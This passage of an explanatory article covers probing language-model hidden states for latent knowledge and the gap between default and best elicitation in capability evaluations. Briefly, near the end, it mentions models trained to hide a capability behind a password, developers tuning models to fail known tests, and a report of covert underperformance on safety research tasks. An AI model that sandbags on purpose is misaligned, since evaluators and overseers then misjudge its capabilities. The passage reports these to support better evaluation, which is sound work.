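where I is the identity matrix. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. A probe can only multiply and add, so it works only if the hidden state contains the information in a fairly simple form.

Studies of probes often report a score written with a capital letter:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Unlike the squared correlation r², R² falls when the estimates are all too high or too low. It is 0 for a method that always guesses the average and negative for one that does worse.

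### Decoding a map from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this method on 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world. Their probes estimated latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.88 for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.91 for the largest, which has 70 billion weights. For places within New York City, the R² was only 0.22 and 0.36. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, was barely more accurate than the linear one.

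The smallest Llama 2 scored 0.00 on population density in GeoLLM when given only coordinates, even though its weights contain a good deal of information about where named places are. It couldn't use that information to identify a place from its coordinates.

The wording of the prompt affected the probe less than it affects written answers. Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little difference to the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens there noticeably reduced it, so a hidden state depends on the prompt too.

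Longitude is awkward to estimate as a single number because 179° east and 179° west are close together on the ground but far apart numerically. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided this problem by having a probe estimate each place's position in three dimensions. For Llama 3 8B, the average error on unseen places was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. The test left out about 7,000 places whose country the model got wrong, so the error for all places would probably be larger. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 in a test that treats longitude as a circle.

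### Estimating economic statistics

A probe can also estimate quantities that resemble population density. Buckmann and colleagues, at the Bank of England, tested this on nine statistics for 3,142 US counties and another nine for 1,986 US companies. They gave the model unfinished sentences, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and took its completion as its written answer. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt, from the 25th of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers.

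They trained and tested the probe five times, each time on a different split of the data. Each split kept all the counties in a US state together, in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't do well just by learning that counties in Alabama tend to have similar values. They did not group the companies in this way. The table shows Spearman's ρ for some of the statistics.

| Statistic | Written answer | Probe |
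|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| County income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Share of county mortgages at least 90 days late | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Company's total assets | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Company's ratio of costs to revenue | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| Company's price-to-book ratio | 0.39 | 0.28 |

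The written answers were about as good as the probe on common statistics such as population, but usually much worse on less common ones. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, the probe's ρ was 0.16 higher on average. The gap was larger for two smaller models.

Many of the written population figures were exactly right, especially for large counties. For the other county statistics that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, the written answers bunched on a few values, much as ratings do. The probe's estimates were spread out but rarely exact. This suggests that the model had memorized many population figures but had learned only roughly where late mortgages were more common.

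A reasoning model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with eight for the ordinary model it was based on. Despite this extra reasoning, a probe on the ordinary model's hidden states was more accurate than either model's written answers on most statistics.

The researchers also tried asking a direct question, giving five examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but having the model complete a sentence worked best on average. They did not try averaging the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. That might have separated counties with the same written estimate, so some of the 16-point gap may be recoverable without hidden states.

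### What the probe had that the model did not

The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on the true values for about 2,500 counties, while the model answered the main prompt without any. Those values indicate what the statistic means and how it varies, which can matter a great deal. For burglaries per 100,000 people in EU regions, the written answers had a ρ of −0.43, and the probe scored 0.62. Anyone with a few true values could have noticed that the written ranking was backward, and reversing it would have given 0.43 without access to hidden states.

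Buckmann and colleagues trained the probe on smaller samples to find out how many true values it needed. With only 50 examples, it was more accurate than the written answers on nearly all the statistics. A probe can learn the scale and a rough pattern from 50 examples, but not the values for thousands of other counties, so most of the information that distinguishes one county from another must come from the model.

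They also looked for a way to estimate a statistic without any of its true values:

- Training on the other statistics for the same places usually did worse than the written answers.
- Training on the same statistic in other countries also did worse on average.
- Training on the true values of the other statistics, plus the model's own written answers for the target statistic, beat those written answers by 7.2 points on average.

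The last method used a small neural network instead of a linear probe. It can outperform the answers it learns from because many of their errors are inconsistent. If a model writes 2% for one struggling county and 5% for a similar one, the network can't easily reproduce both figures from similar hidden states, so it learns something in between. Some of the gain may also come from the other statistics, since a county's income helps predict its late mortgages, but those statistics weren't enough without the written answers.

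The failure of the first two methods suggests that hidden states have no single direction for "high" across all statistics, so a probe has to learn separately how each statistic relates to the hidden state.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

For facts with names as answers, Gekhman and colleagues proposed a formal definition of hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. It builds on their measure of how reliably correct answers score above wrong ones, which for a single question is

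K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score can also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance could explain.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score came from a probe that used the model's hidden state, after it had read the question and an answer, to estimate whether the answer was right. The three external scores were the probability that the model would generate the answer, the same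 probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for six answers, but not the length-adjusted probability.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
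|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | *3/8* | *5/8* | *8/8* |

The probe scored both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so it ranked all eight pairs correctly. K depends only on this ranking. Every score was below 0.5, so the probe would have rejected all six answers if the researchers had used it to label each one right or wrong.

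The probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average relative lead over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always asking the model whether an answer was correct, so these models were better at recognizing correct answers than at producing them.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a 0.3% chance per attempt has only about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that. Some correct answers will have ranked first by luck, especially where the model gave few different wrong answers.

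In practice, a probe can select the correct answer only if the model generates it. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the samples, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

The probe might have learned partly to tell ordinary-looking names from odd ones because of how the researchers chose its training examples. The correct examples were the answers the model gave when the software always picked the likeliest token, while the incorrect ones were sampled with a setting that makes unlikely tokens much more common. The probe did learn more than which answers are likely, since in the Volvo example it ranked an answer the model almost never writes above the model's most common answer. Comparing the probe with a classifier that saw only the text of the answers would have shown how much the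 hidden states added.

### How much the output probabilities already contain

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked versions of Qwen3 whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid.

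The smallest version, with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES every time and so scored exactly 50%. But the log-probability of YES minus that of NO tended to be larger for valid conclusions. The researchers measured this with the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a larger difference than a randomly chosen invalid one.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
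| Written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Log-probabilities with an adjusted cutoff, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Log-probabilities, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model was so biased toward YES that the difference was always above zero, even for invalid conclusions. Counting an answer as YES only when the difference reached about 2.9 raised its accuracy to 81.0%. The researchers chose this cutoff using other sets of logical arguments. The largest model instead failed to write either YES or NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses.

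Adding four worked examples to the smallest model's prompt raised its accuracy to 81.4%, almost the same level as adjusting the cutoff did. The examples shifted the log-probability differences so that they centered on zero, but left their order largely unchanged. On this task, few-shot prompting seems to have worked mainly by correcting the model's bias toward YES. Correcting bias may also be part of how labeled examples teach a model a rating scale.

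This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers' scores, and a bias that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change that order. The right comparison is therefore with the last two rows of the table, where the probe was ahead by 0.076 in the smallest model and by about 0.01 in the other two. In this task, the probabilities rank conclusions almost as well as the hidden states do. For facts about authors and spouses, the difference was much larger, at least in Gemma. Models may lose less information between the hidden state and the output on yes-or-no questions about logic than on questions about names.

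Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves. A classifier using only ten visible features of each answer, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The answers in *Inside-Out* were short names, so their length and format would probably reveal less about correctness.

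### Patterns without meaning

Another objection is that a probe's success is weak evidence of what the model understands. Gary Marcus made this argument against Gurnee and Tegmark's maps in *muddles about models*, where he accepted their results but replied that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models."

In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) tried to show how easily such maps appear. They took places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, added noise to the coordinates, mixed in irrelevant features and fed everything into a small, untrained network. A probe on the network's internal values still produced a rough map.

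However, the network's input included the coordinates, so the probe only had to recover what the researchers had put there. Llama 2 received only a name, so the location had to come from its weights. The experiment shows that a probe can succeed when a network contains the information but has no understanding.

Their other example is harder to answer. They trained a probe to predict inflation from a language model's hidden states as the model read sentences by US central bankers. They then gave the model invented sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds. The probe predicted higher inflation when bird numbers rose and lower inflation when they fell, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices. The probe had apparently learned to respond partly to the language of increase and decrease, regardless of what was changing.

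The logic task has a similar weakness. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, although nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows from premises they haven't seen. The probe must have relied on how plausible the conclusions sounded. With the premises, the AUC was 0.96, so part of the signal depended on the logic.

Probes sometimes find little. In another task, an ant moved around a grid and the model had to say whether a stated final position was correct. The correct and incorrect positions looked alike, so the probe couldn't rely on plausibility. On paths of four to six moves, its AUC was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

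A model may not use even a genuine signal when it answers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test use by changing the internal values and observing the output. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with one neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Setting it to different values changed the decade that Llama 2 predicted for a work. Buckmann and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results show that information about late mortgages is available, but not whether the model uses it to answer.

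### Whether the map comes from the model or the labels

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a further objection to their own result. A model might store only which country each place is in, not where the countries are. The probe could then learn each country's location from its training labels and put every place near the middle of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. The *proximity error* is 0 for a perfect estimate and 0.5 for random guessing. For the largest Llama 2, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had seen no places in the country. The probe tended to put unseen countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They regard this as only weak evidence that the model stores positions.

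Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compared Llama 2 with *static word vectors*, lists of numbers based on which words tend to appear near each other. These vectors don't involve processing a prompt, and a word has the same vector in every context. He also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, so that places with the same name had different vectors. The table shows results for places that had an article vector.

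| What the probe used | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the vectors for the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Vector for the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama 2 7B's hidden state | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Word associations alone are therefore enough for a rough map, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why coordinates can be decoded from them. Llama 2's map was considerably more accurate, but a method that used only each place's country, and predicted the average position of that country's training places, scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's estimates and the true values was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

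When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average. Leaving out one country is an easier test because its neighbors remain in the training data, and a probe can place Belgium near France if their hidden states are similar.

These results weaken the claim that Llama 2 contains a map more than the claim that it has latent knowledge. A model that associates a town with Belgium, and Belgium with France, has information about the town, whatever form that information takes. But it is too coarse to tell neighborhoods apart.

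### How far the economic results answer the objection

The labels could play a similar role in the economic study. The model's internal states may encode that a county is rural and poor, while the probe learns from the labels that such counties have more late mortgage payments. In that case, the model never stored anything about the county's mortgages, and the probe supplied the connection.

Leaving out whole states makes it harder for the probe to succeed by relying on its training labels, though nearby states remain in the training data. Buckmann and colleagues also ran a stricter test, training the probe only on state values and then having it estimate county values. State values contain no information about how counties within a state differ. The probe still beat the model's written answers on most statistics, and on the US data it generally did better than giving each county its state's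 value. It failed badly on population, where the Llama probe did worse than random guessing.

A *generic prompt*, which contains only the name of the county or company, gives a clue to how much the labels contribute. It doesn't mention the statistic, so nothing in it prompts the model to estimate one. For counties, the probe did better with the full sentence than with the name alone, which suggests that mentioning the statistic made the model retrieve relevant information. For companies, the probe did equally well with either prompt on most statistics. The hidden state may have held only a general description of the company, such as its size and industry, and the probe may have learned from the labels how to predict a financial ratio from that description.

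A classifier trained on the same labels but without access to the model can measure the labels' contribution more directly, as the learners without pretraining did in GeoLLM. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) included such a classifier. In that study, four models judged whether each request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or reasoning, and whether it asked for a change such as a booking. With four examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 68.0% of requests. A probe trained on 1,600 labeled requests scored 94.0%.

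But a classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in the requests, trained on the same 1,600 labels, scored 86.0%. Training on the labels could therefore account for 18 of the 26 points between the probe and the written answers. Such training helps more when the labeling rules are arbitrary, as some of these were. For example, "find a hotel" did not count as asking for a change, even if the user would probably go on to book a room. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe scored 60.5% and the text classifier 35.9%, so the hidden states contained more than simple word patterns.

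Choo and colleagues caution that their gap applies only to the conditions they tested, and that the models might give the right labels with another prompt or further training. The 16-point gap in the economic study is limited in the same way, because it compares a probe with only one way of asking, the best of the four that Buckmann and colleagues tried.

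## What this means for capability evaluations

Like the written answers that Buckmann and colleagues compared with their probe, any test score describes a model together with a way of asking. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between two scores for the same model on the same test:

elicitation gap = score with the best elicitation found − score with the default query

If the default prompt is coordinates alone, GPT-3.5's gap on population density was 0.73 − 0.22 = 0.51. Nobody knows the best way to ask, so the measured gap grows whenever someone finds a better one. Part of the gap may also come from context that supplies the answer, so GeoLLM needed a comparison with learners that had no pretraining.

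### Why a low score doesn't prove that a capability is missing

A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and repeating the same request doesn't change that. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) had three models write 300 stories and pieces of advice about people with everyday problems. None of them solved the problem through divine intervention, coincidence or some other unexplained cause (95% confidence interval 0–1.2%). When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the same models gave them in 80–87% of attempts. The interval accounts for chance variation in answers to the first kind of request, but not for the effect of changing the request.

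How much a failure should count depends on how well the test finds the capability in models that have it. Let π be the tester's initial estimate of the chance that the model has the capability, and q the chance that the test would bring it out if so. If a model without the capability always fails, then

P(capability absent, given a failure) = (1 − π) / [(1 − π) + π(1 − q)]

Suppose π is 0.5. If the test finds the capability only half the time, the chance that the model lacks it rises from 50% to 67% after a failure. If the test finds it 95% of the time, the chance rises to 95%.

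Testers rarely know q. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, points out that prompting techniques keep improving, so it is hard to tell whether a better technique would overturn a negative result. One way to estimate q is to hide a capability on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes models trained to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the capability is there, so they can measure how well each elicitation technique brings it out without the password. However, a deliberately hidden capability may be easier or harder to find than one that a model fails to show for other reasons.

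### From factual questions to long tasks

Most of the evidence on recall comes from questions with short answers, but many evaluations test *agents*, models that work through a long task using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Scaffolding* is the software that connects the model to its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and prompts it for the next action. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers short questions effective for measuring what a model knows, but not enough to measure how much it would help a scientist.

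Some recall failures matter less for an agent. One with mapping software could look up the address for a pair of coordinates, as Manvi and colleagues did for GPT-3.5. But it would still have to realize that it needed to, and agents sometimes guess at things they could have looked up.

Small improvements at each step can also compound over a long task. If an agent must complete 20 steps in a row and can't recover from a mistake, a 95% chance of success at each step gives it a 36% chance of finishing. Raising the chance at each step to 98% gives it a 67% chance. An elicitation gap of 3 points per step would then become a gap of 31 points on the whole task.

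METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measured how much elicitation helps on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, writing programs and answering difficult questions with the help of the web. An agent based on the pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time in simple scaffolding. The June 2023 version, which had OpenAI's *post-training* (the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant), succeeded 30% of the time in the same scaffolding. METR saw about as large an improvement when it replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its best agent.

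METR then tried to raise the success rate by improving the prompts, adding tools, and having the agent generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored these actions, and the agent took the highest-scoring one. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concludes that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work, though it expected considerable room for improvement to remain. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so that model's 5% score may be too low.

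The scaffolding could also make results worse. Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's simplest one did. An evaluator who had used only one of those two programs would have underestimated the model without any sign that something was wrong.

The earlier results on recall therefore apply only partly to agents. With agents too, one way of asking can hide what a model has learned. But the same kind of training can affect recall and agent performance differently. Instruction tuning made factual recall worse in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, while OpenAI's post-training, which includes instruction tuning, made METR's agents six times as successful.

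### What published studies test and report

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how well published research keeps up with the models it is supposed to describe. From 112,303 papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026, they selected 18,574 that evaluated named language models on applied tasks, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and science. A language model extracted the details from these papers, and two people coded a sample to check its output.

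The study compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each paper, it measured the gap in score between the strongest model the paper tested and the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months behind. Only about one paper in six tested the best model available, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

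The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Most papers don't give the date of testing, and for these Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points, though researchers who report dates may be more careful in their choice of model.

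Vague model names add to the uncertainty. For about 9% of the papers from 2025, the audit lists GPT-3.5 or an older model as the strongest one tested. Most of these papers said only "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 even though the service was using newer models by then. Matching "ChatGPT" to a model by date lowers the overall median only to 9.01 points, so the problem is minor for the audit but serious for anyone who wants to know what a particular paper tested.

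The full text was available for about a quarter of the papers. The table shows how many of these papers reported each setting, counting only those to which the setting applied.

| Setting | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether thinking was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of testing | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every configuration setting that applied | 1.2% |

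These figures measure what papers report, so they don't show how many studies used weak elicitation. A study may have used thinking without mentioning it, or described its prompt and still used a bad one. But readers of most of these papers can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from the settings. Despite this, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

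They did not repeat any of the studies with newer models or better settings, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind, but found no evidence of this. Outdated models are therefore a problem for favorable results as well as unfavorable ones.

Their evidence on the size of the elicitation gap is weaker. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a coding benchmark and multiply it by nine factors for worse settings to get 9.9%. Six of the factors are estimates. The other three come from direct measurements, but each of those also involves a change of model. They also cite METR as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the model version, but METR found that OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that METR's own improvements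 made less.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games, shows how much scaffolding can matter for a current model. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, tests models in two setups. The *Standard* setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* setup uses features that each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

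ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the scores for both setups at six levels of thinking.

| Thinking effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter setup at the lowest reasoning effort than in the Standard setup at the highest. In the Standard setup, more thinking generally raised the score, so an evaluator who varied only the effort might have concluded that the model could solve little more than 60% of the benchmark. Effort hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter setup. Testing one setting at a time can therefore miss most of the elicitation gap.

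The setup with better elicitation also cost less. The best run in the Standard setup cost about $26,000, while the best in the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, presumably because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100% in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures that put it at 70.3% with the Standard setup.

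Adding an address to coordinates may give away part of the answer, but the Provider Adapter gives the model no new information about the games. The Standard setup already includes everything a player needs, and the model itself writes the additional text, as it does when thinking. The 37-point gap for GPT-6 Astra is therefore good evidence of an ability that the Standard setup doesn't elicit.

ARC Prize still has reason to keep the Standard setup, because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. On this view, a model that loses track when its hidden reasoning disappears has a real weakness that special software shouldn't hide.

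OpenAI had objected to the Standard approach before GPT-6. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test because the software discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argues in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers adapt their software to each model, so a deliberately generic setup does not reflect how people use models.

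Both arguments are sound. The Standard score is better for predicting how a model will perform in simple, generic software, while the Provider Adapter score is better for predicting what a competent developer could build with it.

Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other can mislead. In ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-5.6 has 7.78% and GPT-6 has 99.95% in the same column, a difference of 92 points. The GPT-5.6 score matches the official test that discarded its reasoning, while the GPT-6 score matches the Provider Adapter. With the Standard setup for both, the difference is about 55 points, if ARC Prize did not change that setup in between. GPT-6 was still a very large improvement, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The 99.95% score needed both the software and a model strong enough to benefit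 from it.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score on its leaderboard and labels them. It also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup where the model could write and run its own code. The model built programs to solve mazes and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no such help.

### Choosing a setup for the purpose

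Safety tests need strong elicitation because underestimating a dangerous capability can be costly. METR (2024), in guidelines it published alongside its experiment, gives three reasons:

- Someone may steal or download the model and train it further.
- If a company releases a model widely, many users will try many prompts, and some may find a better one than the evaluators did.
- A developer could adjust a model to fail a known test while leaving the underlying capability mostly intact. Active elicitation makes this harder.

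The right strength of elicitation also depends on who might misuse the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Results from a setup that needs a team of engineers are weak evidence of what a lone amateur could do. A well-funded group could gain a lot from elicitation. AISI cites research in which it improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

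For this reason, METR recommends a safety margin for improvements that others might make after the test. Its own result suggests why the size of the margin is hard to choose. An evaluator starting with the pretrained GPT-4 would have needed to allow for a rise from 5% to at least 30%, while one starting with the finished model might have needed a margin of only a few points.

A model may also underperform because of how a task is framed or because of its own motives, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), and better context may not fix that.

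Evaluators need to hold something fixed when they compare models, but it need not be the prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) recommends that outside evaluators always score answers in the same way, but choose whether to use the same prompts and settings based on the evaluation's purpose. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies that includes those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Identical wording can be unfair because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another. Evaluators could instead give every model the same amount of prompt tuning and let the wording vary.

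A test meant to predict ordinary use should resemble the setup people will use, whether or not that is the default. If customers will type short questions into an app that has thinking turned off, the best score from a week of prompt engineering will overstate how well the model performs for them. A test that provides only coordinates will understate performance if the app will look up an address before it asks the model about a place.

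According to the International Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means that the result reflects the ability being tested and not a fault in the test. *External validity* means that the result carries over to real conditions. A low score caused by a badly formatted prompt would lack internal validity, and a score from an unrealistic setup could lack external validity.

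### Searching for better elicitation without inflating the score

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can overstate what a model can do. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy with each is 50%. Chance typically moves each score by about 5 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 59%. In practice, every prompt is tested on the same questions, so the scores will be somewhat correlated and the inflation will usually be smaller.

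The solution is to choose the prompt on some questions and report the score on others. The International Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a benchmark has 100 questions and 25 are used for the final score, the standard error is about 10 points at 50% accuracy, twice that of the full set. The Network adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, so evaluators with a large benchmark can reserve more of its questions for the final score.

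An evaluator also has to decide which failures to fix. METR's guidelines divide them into three groups:

- *Spurious failures* have a simple fix that works on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, an answer in the wrong format or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce them during tuning but leave them alone in the final test.
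- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps with some tasks and harms others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of time. Evaluators can treat these in either way, as long as they work on them during tuning first if they don't fix them in the final test.

A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if adding the same sentence to every prompt would fix it, as when a model doesn't know the current date. It is real if the model lacks a fact that only one task requires. The classification also depends on which tools the evaluator thinks the model should have. A failure to recognize places from their coordinates seems real if each prompt needs a different address, but spurious if the model should have mapping software, which fixes the problem for nearly every place at once.

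METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it describes the guidelines as informed guesses. To help find out whether the guesses are wrong, METR recommends that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that ideally another team then try to do so. It also recommends that evaluators test their methods on a password-locked model, which would help to estimate q.

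AISI's protocol also recommends establishing a baseline, running a small pilot study, and sharing both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. A list of failed attempts makes a negative result more informative because readers can see which explanations the evaluators already tested.

### What a report should state

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They consider three items essential: the exact model version, whether thinking was on, and whether the paper describes the best available AI, typical products or one class of model. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. The checklist isn't settled yet, since its separate specification lists the model version and the date of testing as the essential items instead.

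None of the 13 headings mentions fine-tuning or leaked answers, which have caused much of the difficulty in interpreting tests of latent knowledge. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol that also covers *pre-registration*, in which researchers write down their plan before running the test. This makes it harder to choose the most favorable prompt or measure afterward.

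The table combines these concerns with the ones that came up in the experiments on recall, ratings and map coordinates.

| Subject | What the report should state | What it allows a reader to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of testing | Which system the result describes |
| Prompt | Full wording, the number of other prompts tried and the questions used to choose among them | Whether the score comes from one way of asking or from the best of many |
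| Context | Everything added to the question, and where it came from | Whether the model could do the task from the bare query or needed help to identify the subject |
| Thinking | On or off, and how much | Whether a failure is one of direct recall or persists after thinking |
| Samples | Attempts per question, sampling settings and how the score combines the answers | Whether the model is reliably right or only occasionally |
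| Tools | Tools, scaffolding, memory between steps and limits on time or cost | Whether the result describes the model alone or a larger system |
| Tuning | Number and source of training examples, and any overlap with the test | Whether the model already had the ability or may have learned it from the examples |
| Leaked answers | Checks for memorized test questions, and scores for learners that get the same context without pretraining | Whether a high score is evidence of latent knowledge |

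The conclusion should then be no broader than the setup. A good summary of GeoLLM's population density results would give the scores with coordinates alone and with the full prompt, the number of training examples, the source of the place names, and the score of the best learner without pretraining. It would be too broad to conclude from the coordinate results that language models can't estimate population density, or from the full-prompt results that GPT-3.5 knows it.
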